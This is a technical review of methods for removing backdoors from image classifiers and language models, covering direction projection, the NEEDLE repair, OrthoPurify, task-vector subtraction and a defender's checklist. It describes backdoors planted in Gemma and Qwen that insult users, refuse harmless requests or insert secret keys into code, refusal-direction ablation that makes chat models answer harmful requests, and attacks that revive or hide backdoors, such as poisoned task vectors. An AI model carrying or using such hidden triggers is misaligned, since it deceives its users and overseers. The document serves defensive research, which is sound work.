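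Arditi and colleagues introduced the weight edit in 2024 for a purpose other than removing backdoors. They found a direction in chat models that controls refusal, and removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests. But ablation at the last layer can have too little effect or make a model collapse, and *Centered Ablation* (2026) analyses why.

How well a backdoor can be corrected depends heavily on the choice of layer. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean difference from the activations of one layer at run time, without changing the weights. They tried five points in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Under the WaNet attack, the classifier labelled 7% of triggered images correctly when they subtracted at the second point and 90% when they subtracted at the third. BadNets was easy to correct at all five points, while an attack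 whose trigger differs for every image could be corrected only at the last. At the best point, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 combinations of attack, data set and network.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested the weight edit on ViT-B/16 classifiers that others had backdoored and published. The models covered three data sets and seven attacks, including BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

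To find the direction, the researchers took pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger added, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. To test whether the direction controls the backdoor, they added it to the activations of clean images at a single layer, which made the models give the attacker's label for 93.7% of the images on average. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%. These figures use a separate direction for each part of the image. When the researchers changed only the token that the classifier reads its answer from, the figures fell to 67.6% and 21.3%.

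For the weight edit, they chose the layer where the two steering scores jumped most. They then projected that layer's direction out of the embedding layer and every attention and MLP output matrix. The table covers the 33 models with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90% before the edit.

| Data set | Models | ASR before and after | CA before and after | Triggered images classified correctly |
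|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% | 2.3% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 2.6% → 51.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 0.8% → 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% → 6.7% | 82.8% → 82.0% | 2.1% → 64.7% |

The last column shows whether the repaired models give the right answer on triggered images or just a different wrong one. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap to the trigger, which distorts the image.

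The edit failed only against Blended on CIFAR-100, where ASR fell from 99.5% to 53.9% in a model with 5% of its training data poisoned. ASR ended below 5% for every other attack. The Blended trigger is a picture laid over the whole image, so the model has to recognize different features in different places, and the layer-by-layer analysis suggests that one direction may not capture them all. That cannot be the full explanation, since the same edit removed Blended from the CIFAR-10 models. A defender could project out several directions at once, replacing $dd^\top$ with the projection onto the subspace they span, as *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) does for activations. Karayalçin and colleagues did not try this.

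Their detailed tables show a problem that the text does not discuss. In the CIFAR-100 model poisoned with TrojanNN, a patch attack, recall for what appears to be the attacker's target class fell from 90% to 0% after the edit. The repaired model evidently no longer classified any images of that class correctly, yet overall accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 81.6%. With WaNet, recall fell from 75% to 14%. Average accuracy almost completely hides this damage, which a shared target label could also cause in subtraction.

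Such damage is likely because of how the direction is computed. In the later layers, the representation of a triggered image differs from that of its clean copy partly because it already encodes the target class. The mean difference therefore combines the response to the trigger with the representation of the class, and projection removes both.

Karayalçin and colleagues say that their method is "not intended as a defense", because a defender cannot expect to know the trigger in advance. Subtraction with a real forget set has the same limitation, since it also requires knowing the trigger.

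### When the backdoor direction overlaps with refusal

Repairing a language model can make it less safe without lowering its benchmark scores. Kim, Lampos and Drayson measured this effect in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, which introduced their NEEDLE repair. They planted backdoors in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B with two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a sentence giving the current year. Each trigger produced one of three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing a harmless request, or inserting a secret key into code.

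At every layer, they averaged activations over the responses to 100 ordinary prompts and to the same prompts with the trigger. From the difference $\delta$ they removed any component along the ordinary average $\mu$,

$$\tilde b=\delta-\frac{\mu^\top\delta}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\,\mu,$$

and scaled the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction $b$. Averaging over the whole response was essential. When they measured activations only at the last token of the prompt, removing the resulting direction left the insult backdoor in Gemma with an ASR of 100%.

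Plain projection of $b$ reduced that ASR from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that Gemma answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points. On Qwen, it rose by almost 13 points.

The researchers trace this to an overlap between the backdoor direction and the directions that control refusal. They paired responses in which the models refused harmful requests with responses in which the models complied. The mean difference within pairs gave one refusal direction, and the main variations in that difference across pairs gave three more. They then measured the cosine similarity between $b$ and the closest direction in the subspace spanned by these four directions.

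| Hidden behaviour | Gemma, one refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, one refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Inserts a key into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

A random direction in a space of about 2,500 dimensions would score roughly 0.04 against a four-dimensional subspace, so even the smallest overlap with all four directions is well above chance. For insults, most of the overlap lies outside the main refusal direction, so a defender who checked only that direction would miss most of it. The other three directions also affect refusals. Removing only them from Gemma's activations at one layer lowered refusals from 95% to 27%, while random changes of the same size left refusals between 64% and 74%.

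### Two edits that protect refusals

NEEDLE projects out the backdoor while trying to keep refusals intact. Let the columns of $R$ be the four refusal directions, and let $u$ be the part of $b$ that lies outside their subspace. The first edit is

$$W^{(1)}=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)\,b.$$

Since $b^\top u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, the edited matrix's output has no component along $b$. The edit doesn't change the output along any refusal direction, because $u$ is orthogonal to all of them.

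This protection makes the change in the weights larger than plain projection does, by a factor of $1/\lVert u\rVert$. The increase is 9% at an overlap of 0.40, but at 0.86 the change almost doubles. If the backdoor direction lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, no such edit would exist.

The first edit preserves what each matrix does with a given input, but editing one layer alters the inputs to the next. NEEDLE therefore works through layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects the drift after each one. At token position $i$, let $z_i$ be the activations inside the MLP and $e_i$ the shift along the four refusal directions that would undo the drift. The second edit changes the MLP's output matrix:

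$$W^{(2)}=W^{(1)}+V\hat C,\qquad \hat C=\arg\min_C\sum_i\lVert Cz_i-e_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert C\rVert^2.$$

$\hat C$ predicts the missing shift from the MLP's activations, and the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the correction small. The matrix $V=R-u(b^\top R)/\lVert u\rVert^2$ maps this prediction to an output with the right refusal components and no component along $b$. Both edits have exact formulas, so neither uses gradient training.

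Most of the benefit comes from the first edit. For the insult backdoor in Gemma, that edit cut the rise in harmful answers from 14.0 to 6.7 points, and the correction then cut it to 5.8. Protecting only the main refusal direction left a rise of 11.6 points. Also editing the early layers removed the backdoor completely, but increased the loss on general benchmarks from 0.2% to about 4%.

### How NEEDLE compares with fine-tuning

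The fairest comparison is with overwrite fine-tuning, which also uses the trigger. It trains the model to give normal answers to 100 prompts that contain the trigger. The table shows the change in harmful answers in percentage points, averaged over the two triggers.

| Model and hidden behaviour | ASR, overwriting | ASR, NEEDLE | Harmful answers, overwriting | Harmful answers, NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
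| Gemma, insults | 0.0% | 1.8% | −10.3 | +4.4 |
| Gemma, refusals | 0.5% | 3.3% | +15.4 | +6.7 |
| Gemma, key in code | 87.8% | 0.0% | +12.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen, insults | 0.5% | 1.5% | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen, refusals | 0.5% | 13.5% | +18.2 | +2.1 |
| Qwen, key in code | 87.8% | 0.0% | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Averaged over all six attacks, NEEDLE left an ASR of 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, compared with just over 29% for overwriting on both. But that advantage comes entirely from the code backdoor, which works only on coding requests. The comparison there was uneven because Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts but trained the overwriting baseline on general instructions. The baseline might have done much better with coding examples.

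On the other two behaviours, overwriting usually removed more of the backdoor. NEEDLE's advantage there was on the refusal backdoors, where it did much less harm to safety than overwriting. Those backdoors were also its hardest case, because the method protects refusals and the behaviour to remove is a refusal. The researchers had to change the procedure for these backdoors and compare activations on the same ordinary answer with and without the trigger in the prompt.

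NEEDLE reduces Qwen's rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.7 points across six attacks, but this is due to a 28.5-point drop on one insult backdoor. On the other five attacks, the rate rose by an average of about one point.

Methods that do not use the trigger were less reliable. Li and Kim's channel-resetting repair left an average ASR of 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen. CROW, which fine-tunes a model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer, reduced the average ASR to 5.0% on Gemma, but it also lowered benchmark performance by 15% and raised the rate of harmful answers by almost 20 points.

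NEEDLE also cut the ASR of an insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. In two smaller models that had learned the backdoor through full fine-tuning instead of a LoRA adapter, it reduced the ASR to 5% and 2%. The low-rank repair can therefore work even when the backdoor was not trained with a low-rank adapter.

The method needs only 100 ordinary prompts with triggered copies, 100 refused and 100 compliant responses to harmful requests, and a classifier to tell these apart. The defender must know the trigger but doesn't need a clean reference model or the poisoned data. Kim and colleagues did not test the method on backdoors designed to evade this kind of repair, or check whether later fine-tuning brings a removed backdoor back.

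### Projecting the task vector itself

A defender can also project directions out of the weight change since pre-training. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called OrthoPurify, which needs the pre-trained weights and 64 clean examples but no trigger.

The defender fine-tunes the pre-trained model on those examples for eight steps. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition then gives the ten strongest directions in the suspect model's change $\Delta W$ and in the clean one. Most directions in the suspect change have a close match in the clean change. Those more than 50 degrees away from any match form the columns of $D$, and the method removes them:

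$$W'=W-\Delta W\,DD^\top.$$

Because $D$ is on the right, the edit removes the layer's response to certain input directions, whereas NEEDLE removes directions from the layer's output. The edit also leaves the pre-trained part of the weights unchanged, so it would not remove a weakness to the trigger already present in that part.

The main tests used LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, two models that answer questions about images and write captions. ASR fell to 0% for all six attacks on both models and both tasks. A control experiment supports the explanation. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions from the ten left an average ASR of 37% to 71%, depending on the attack. But keeping only the suspicious directions did not preserve a strong backdoor. The backdoor also depends on the ordinary task directions, so the two skills are not fully separate even here.

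The repair sometimes hurt the model's normal performance. On LLaVA, the question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4 for one attack, and from 71.0 to 66.9 on a model that had no backdoor. An attacker who knew the method could also push the backdoor closer to the clean directions. ASR then stayed above 91% at the 50-degree threshold, and the defender had to lower the threshold to 20 degrees to remove the backdoor.

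### Choosing between projection and subtraction

None of these studies compares projection with task-vector subtraction on the same backdoored models. Kim and colleagues come closest by comparing projection with Li and Kim's method, but that method does not subtract a vector. Yang, Zhou and colleagues compare OrthoPurify with fine-tuning and pruning. They removed a BadNets backdoor from a CLIP ViT-L/14 classifier, cutting ASR from 95.3% to 0% with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, but they did not test subtraction on that classifier.

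Subtraction and projection may fail on different attacks. Subtraction was least effective against BadNets, which projection removed completely from the CIFAR-100 vision transformers. Against Blended on CIFAR-100, subtraction left an ASR of 0.2% on CLIP, while projection left 53.9% in one of the vision transformers. The comparison is inconclusive because the networks and their training differ too much.

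For a large language model with a known trigger, projection is the better first choice. It requires no training, and the defender can explicitly protect a behaviour such as refusal, whereas no equivalent protection has been tested for subtraction. Subtraction is more attractive for CLIP classifiers, where it has the stronger record, and for backdoors that do not fit into one direction, because a task vector can change each weight differently. Subtraction also lets the defender accept less complete removal to preserve more accuracy. If the trigger is unknown but the pre-trained weights are available, OrthoPurify avoids the reconstruction step that subtraction would need.

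A defender who has caught some triggered inputs may be able to find a direction without understanding the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues estimated a direction from inputs that a detector would have flagged, and after ten such inputs their run-time repair classified between 42% and 89% of triggered images correctly. Nobody has yet turned such an estimate into a weight edit. Even a good estimate would describe only the trigger that produced it, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* points out, so other patterns might still activate the backdoor.

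## How much to subtract, and what partial subtraction leaves behind

A defender who subtracts a vector has to choose the scaling coefficient α, unlike one who projects out a direction. Part of the backdoor survives if α is too small, while too large an α worsens the model's performance on clean inputs and may make it predict the attacker's label less often where that label is correct. A defender who checks only attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA) will miss some of these failures.

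### Choosing α when the trigger is known

Abdelraheem and colleagues choose α by a grid search on validation images, about 2,000 for SUN397 and 5,000 each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A larger α usually lowers both CA and ASR, so choosing the best value requires a rule. The common one is to set a floor on CA and take the α with the lowest ASR above that floor. Ilharco and colleagues required 95% of the original accuracy on their control task, and QVec uses similar percentages. Such floors can still allow most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning to be lost. The backdoored ImageNet classifiers had an accuracy of about 67.5%, compared with 59.6% for the original CLIP, so a 90% floor would let accuracy fall to 60.8%, losing 85% of the gain. It is safer to set the floor on the gain itself, for example by requiring the repair to keep 80% of it.

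With a known trigger, the exact value of α seems to matter little. Abdelraheem and colleagues repeated the WaNet repairs with α 10% below and 10% above the best value:

| Data set | CA before repair | CA, α 10% lower | CA, best α | CA, α 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 88.66% | 87.76% | 87.61% | 87.39% |
| SUN397 | 74.71% | 73.58% | 73.31% | 73.08% |
| ImageNet | 67.64% | 66.09% | 65.77% | 65.42% |

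Even at the lower value, ASR was at most 0.11%, but this test covered only WaNet. BadNets would have been a harder case, since its results varied most between runs.

The loss in accuracy also appears to grow faster than α, so the last part of the subtraction reduces accuracy the most for its size. Going from the lower value of α to the higher one accounts for about 35% of the total loss on each data set. That share would be 20% if the loss were proportional to α and 40% if it were proportional to α². The exact share is uncertain because the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

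### Stopping too early with a proxy trigger

A defender who has only a proxy trigger can measure ASR only on the proxy. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that ASR on the real trigger keeps falling after ASR on the proxy has reached zero. They therefore keep raising α for a fixed number of further steps, typically ten, stopping early if CA reaches its floor.

The first-order calculation used earlier for proxies explains the gap. With $s$ again for the lead of the attacker's label and $g$ for its average gradient, the values of α that bring the lead to zero on the real trigger and on the proxy have the ratio

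$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{real}}}{\alpha_{\text{proxy}}}=\frac{s_{\text{real}}}{s_{\text{proxy}}}\cdot\frac{\lVert g_{\text{proxy}}\rVert^2}{g_{\text{real}}\cdot g_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

If the two leads are equal and the two gradients have the same length, the ratio is 1 divided by the gradients' cosine similarity. At a similarity of 0.7, removing the real backdoor requires an α 43% larger than disabling the proxy does.

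Since further subtraction helps, the estimated vector must overlap with the direction of the real trigger. But the overlap is only partial, and a larger α also magnifies whatever part of the vector affects clean inputs. If the harm to performance on clean inputs grows nearly with the square of α, as it seemed to for WaNet, raising α by 43% almost doubles it.

Ten steps is a rule of thumb. How much the search can subtract in ten steps depends on the grid spacing, and the defender cannot measure the similarity that affects how much it should subtract. The BadNets repair on ViT-L/14 left an ASR of 15% with accuracy still well above its 98% floor, so the search seems to have run out of steps while there was still room to subtract more.

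A defender could estimate the gap better by first testing the repair on a backdoor of their own. They would plant it in a copy of the model, reconstruct its trigger, subtract the resulting vector and record how much further α has to increase before the real trigger stops working. The unknown backdoor may have a different gap, but a margin measured on a similar case is better than a fixed number of steps.

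### A weaker response to the same trigger

As with the original CLIP, an ASR of zero does not prove that the trigger has no effect on a repaired model. Suppose the correct label leads by 1 on a typical photo, and the trigger still reduces that lead by 0.4 after the repair. The trigger then fails on typical photos but succeeds on a dark or blurred one where the correct label leads by only 0.3.

To find this remainder, the defender can record the target label's score on the same images with and without the trigger, average the difference, and repeat the test on the original CLIP or another clean reference. Any extra difference in the repaired model is what remains of the backdoor. Low-quality photos and stronger versions of the trigger, such as a larger patch or a less transparent overlay, are also worth testing.

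### Other patterns that reach the same behaviour

An attacker whose trigger no longer works may look for another pattern that does. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, describes a search for such patterns in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. The researchers first compute a backdoor direction $d$ from the difference in average activations near the end of the network. For each image, they then look for a faint perturbation that maximizes

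$$-\text{CE}(f(x),y_t)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle,$$

where CE is the classification loss for the attacker's label $y_t$, $\varphi(x)$ are the activations, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards getting the attacker's label, and the second rewards getting it by moving the activations along the backdoor direction.

They ran the search on CIFAR-10 models after two repairs. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to match the attention maps of a clean teacher. In this study, a clean model has an attack success rate (ASR) of about 10% on CIFAR-10.

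| Backdoor | Original trigger, after BAN | Alternative triggers, after BAN | Original trigger, after NAD | Alternative triggers, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

NAD almost completely removed the response to all four original triggers. BAN did the same for three of them but left part of the response to the Input-Aware trigger, which differs from image to image. Yet the alternative triggers worked on most images.

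It is less clear that the guided searches succeeded because of the backdoor. Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to perturbations optimized for a single image and a chosen label, and the researchers did not report a success rate for the same search on clean models. They did attack the backdoored models before unlearning, using a search without the term for the backdoor direction. At the same small perturbation size, its success rates for BadNets, WaNet and Blended on ResNet-18 were within six percentage points of those for the guided search after unlearning. The similar rates could mean that unlearning achieved nothing, or that both searches mostly exploited weaknesses that every such network has.

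In a related study that included clean models, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) added the same faint perturbation to every image while keeping the original trigger. After three fine-tuning defences on CIFAR-10, the original trigger worked on 2% to 4% of images on average, and the trigger with the perturbation worked on 91% to 96%. On CLIP models repaired with CleanCLIP, the perturbation raised the average from 26.8% to 80.5%. An attacker who could not see the repaired CLIP model's weights, and computed the perturbation on other repaired models instead, reached 70.2%.

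Averaged over four combinations of small network and data set, the altered triggers worked on 79.3% of images in repaired models and 61.7% in clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, they worked on 85.0% of images in clean models. Most of their success therefore does not require a backdoor. Repaired models were still more vulnerable, especially on Tiny ImageNet, where the triggers worked on 71.0% of images in repaired models and 39.8% in clean ones.

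Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the backdoor remained inside repaired models. They compared how the neurons most involved in the backdoor react to triggered images before and after a repair, on a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. Repaired models often scored high despite a low ASR. Scores were especially high for models repaired with FST, which resets the last layer. This suggests that FST cuts the connection between the backdoor's features and the label but leaves the features in place. Subtraction could do the same if most of the vector's effect came from the last layers, but none of these studies tested a model repaired by subtraction.

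A defender who runs such a search should also run it with the same settings on a clean reference model. The difference between the two success rates is the evidence of a residual backdoor.

### Backdoors that return after brief training

People often fine-tune a model again after downloading it, and a few poisoned examples in the new data may be enough to restore an old backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this on small image classifiers. They repaired backdoored models with five existing methods, then trained them for five epochs on 1,000 images. The number of poisoned images in this set was less than 1% of the number used in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model whose original training data was 5% poisoned.

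All five methods brought ASR down to a very low level, but the backdoor came back quickly after each. ASR rose by about 82 points on average in models repaired by pruning and 85 points in those repaired with FST. Clean models given the same training did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired models must have kept part of it.

One repair, fine-tuning the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and their correct labels, withstood the extra training. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoned data, ASR was 1.3% after the repair and rose only to 2.2% after the extra training. A similar method that used reconstructed triggers was much less robust, so a repair that relies on a proxy for the real trigger may not last. The 2.2% result is compatible with the March 2026 study, where training on correct labels left other patterns able to produce the attacker's label, because a repair can be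 stable against the old trigger and still leave the model open to new ones.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored version in varying proportions. Most repaired models regained an ASR above 20% by the time the backdoored weights made up slightly more than half of the mixture. When a model had been trained on the real trigger with correct labels, its ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%.

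For a model repaired by subtraction, this test takes no extra work. If $\theta_b$ are the backdoored weights and $t$ is the share of the repaired model in the mixture, then

$$(1-t)\,\theta_b+t\,(\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau)=\theta_b-t\alpha\hat\tau.$$

The mixture is the backdoored model with the weight difference subtracted at a smaller α, and the grid search has already measured its attack success rate (ASR). A defender can look up the ASR at half the chosen α. If that ASR is high, the repaired model is probably close to the point where the backdoor returns.

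A backdoor removed by subtraction might return if the repaired model is trained on triggered images with the attacker's label. The defender used the same training to estimate $\hat\tau$, so it should move the repaired model's weights roughly back along the line of the subtraction. How quickly the backdoor would return is unknown, because neither Min and colleagues nor Abdelraheem and colleagues tested it. Raising α would move the repaired model farther from the backdoored one, but accuracy would fall as α grows.

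Min and colleagues propose a better way to move the repaired model away from the backdoored one, called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It fine-tunes the repaired model on correctly labelled images, some clean and some with a reconstructed trigger. At each step, it computes the gradient at a point partway between the repaired and backdoored models, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the repaired model. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, ASR after the extra training was 4.6%, and the repair had lowered accuracy by about two points. A defender could run PAM after a subtraction, though this combination is untested.

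The backdoor can also come back without any change to the weights. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add a faint perturbation to each triggered image, so that the repaired model would respond as it would after the extra training. This raised ASR on CIFAR-10 by 66 points on average. At first the perturbations also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty against that. The final perturbations had little effect on clean models but still worked on repaired ones, so they are stronger evidence of a leftover backdoor than the searches for other patterns.

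### Lost clean skill

Subtraction reduces clean accuracy because the defender's estimate differs from the weight change that the backdoor actually caused. In one experiment in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a model that had already learned the clean task then learned the backdoor quickly, with no significant loss of clean accuracy. Subtracting the exact change from learning the backdoor would restore the earlier model and its clean accuracy. The paper also argues that the clean task and the backdoor share the final classification layer, so their parameters overlap and nobody can completely isolate one from the other. This overlap makes errors in the estimate more harmful.

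Defenders should check accuracy on the target class separately, because the average can hide damage to it. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so an accuracy of 85% on one class has a standard error of about 3.6 points. That is precise enough to detect a large loss but not a small one. Defenders should also test skills outside the fine-tuning task, including refusals in a language model.

### Subtracting too much

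In the two-weight model from earlier, with weights (1, 2), subtracting (0, 1) twice gives the perfect repair, (1, 0). Subtracting it three times gives (1, −1), and the trigger now lowers the score it used to raise. ASR is zero in both cases, so minimizing ASR does not distinguish between them.

Subtracting too much would create a new weakness. In the traffic-sign example, a yellow sticker made the detector read stop signs as speed limits. The same sticker on a real speed-limit sign could then stop the detector from recognizing it, so the attacker would still control the model's output.

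One result from Abdelraheem and colleagues may be an example of this. After they repaired BadNets models on CIFAR-100, the average ASR was 0.02%, or about 2 images in 10,000. The target class was "orange", and 1% of the test images are oranges. If the researchers included those images when measuring ASR, a harmless model with the repaired model's accuracy of about 86% would label about 86 triggered oranges correctly, for an ASR of almost 0.9%. An ASR of 0.02% would then mean that the trigger makes the repaired model less likely to predict "orange".

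The researchers probably left those images out. They define ASR as the share of predictions that match the target label when the trigger is present, without mentioning an exclusion. However, they report an ASR of 0.00% for the unpoisoned CLIP on ImageNet with the target "banana". The ImageNet validation set has 50 bananas among its 50,000 images, and recognizing as few as three of them would have shown up as 0.01%. This inference assumes they used the same evaluation in both experiments.

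Repulsion could still be present even with the oranges left out. A model with 86% accuracy mislabels 14% of the images. If these errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, the model would label about 14 of the 9,900 other images "orange" without any trigger. With the trigger, it labeled roughly 2 of them "orange". The true number without a trigger may be much lower than 14, because oranges look distinctive. A very low ASR can also occur without any repulsion. When Min and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 models on triggered images with correct labels, ASR fell to 0.04% or 0.05%.

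A defender can easily check the amount subtracted by comparing the repaired model's attack success rate (ASR) with how often the model gives the target label to the same images without the trigger. The two rates should match. A higher ASR suggests that part of the backdoor remains, and a lower one suggests that too much was subtracted.

Papers should also state whether they include images of the target class when measuring ASR. The March 2026 study appears to include them, because its clean models have an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. An ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10 therefore means complete removal in that study, but partial failure in a study that excludes them.

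The most useful extra measure is accuracy on triggered images, scored against their true labels. It is high only if the trigger has little effect on the model's predictions. It falls if the backdoor survives or if the trigger now causes a different wrong label. If the test includes images from the target class, it also falls when the trigger steers the model away from the target label on those images. Choosing the α that maximizes this accuracy is also a better rule than choosing the one with the lowest ASR. As α grows, the accuracy should rise while the backdoor fades, then fall once the subtraction does more harm than good.

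Researchers often leave this number out even when correct labels are the aim of the repair. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, fine-tune a model so that images still get their correct label when their features shift as a trigger would shift them. They evaluate the result with clean accuracy, ASR and a combined score, which works out as

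$$\tfrac12\,(\text{fall in ASR}-\text{fall in accuracy}+1).$$

A model that mislabels every triggered image, but never with the attacker's label, gets the same score as one that labels them all correctly. The scale is also misleading, since a pruning defence that left a BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 100% still scored 49.94%.

### Attackers who expect subtraction

Trigger vectors can work on models trained on other data sets, but sharing them as ready-made repairs is dangerous because a shared vector can carry its own backdoor. In *BADTV*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made task vectors with a backdoor that works whether the user adds or subtracts the vector.

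In one test, subtracting such a vector from CLIP reduced its accuracy on traffic signs to 5.7% or less, so the subtraction seemed to have removed the task as intended. But for all five types of backdoor tested, the model gave the attacker's label to at least 99.5% of images with the attacker's trigger. The attack also worked on five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Across five text classification tasks, the attack success rate after subtraction was between 92.5% and 99.5%.

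Hsu and colleagues first inspected the vector with six existing detection methods, but none found the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues' white-square subtraction did not remove it either. Using a smaller scaling coefficient lowered the attack success rate but severely reduced clean accuracy.

These users subtracted a vector to make a model forget a skill, but removing a backdoor uses the same arithmetic. Defenders should therefore compute their own vectors from the model they want to repair and images they trust. If they need the pre-trained weights as a reference, they should get them from the original publisher.

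An attacker could also prepare the model so that further training on the trigger gives a misleading vector. Abdelraheem and colleagues did not test this, whereas the LFPM paper includes an attack on its own method.

### Acceptance checklist

Before using a repaired model, a defender should be able to tick off the following:

1. **Vector:** The defender computed it on this model, with trusted data.
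2. **Choice of α:** The record shows CA and ASR for every value tried. ASR is already low well below the chosen value, and the repair keeps an agreed share of the gain from fine-tuning.
3. **Real trigger:** ASR, without images of the target class, matches the rate at which the model gives the target label to the same images without the trigger. Stronger versions of the trigger also fail.
4. **True labels:** Accuracy on triggered images is close to accuracy on clean ones, including for images of the target class.
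5. **Clean skill:** Accuracy has held up on the target class and on tasks outside the fine-tuning data.
6. **Other triggers:** A search for altered and alternative triggers succeeds no more often than on a clean reference model.
7. **Revival:** Brief training of a copy on a few triggered images restores the backdoor no faster than it plants one in the clean reference.

A defender who has only a proxy trigger cannot complete items 3 and 4. They can run the same tests on the proxy, but should record the real trigger's ASR as unknown, not as zero.
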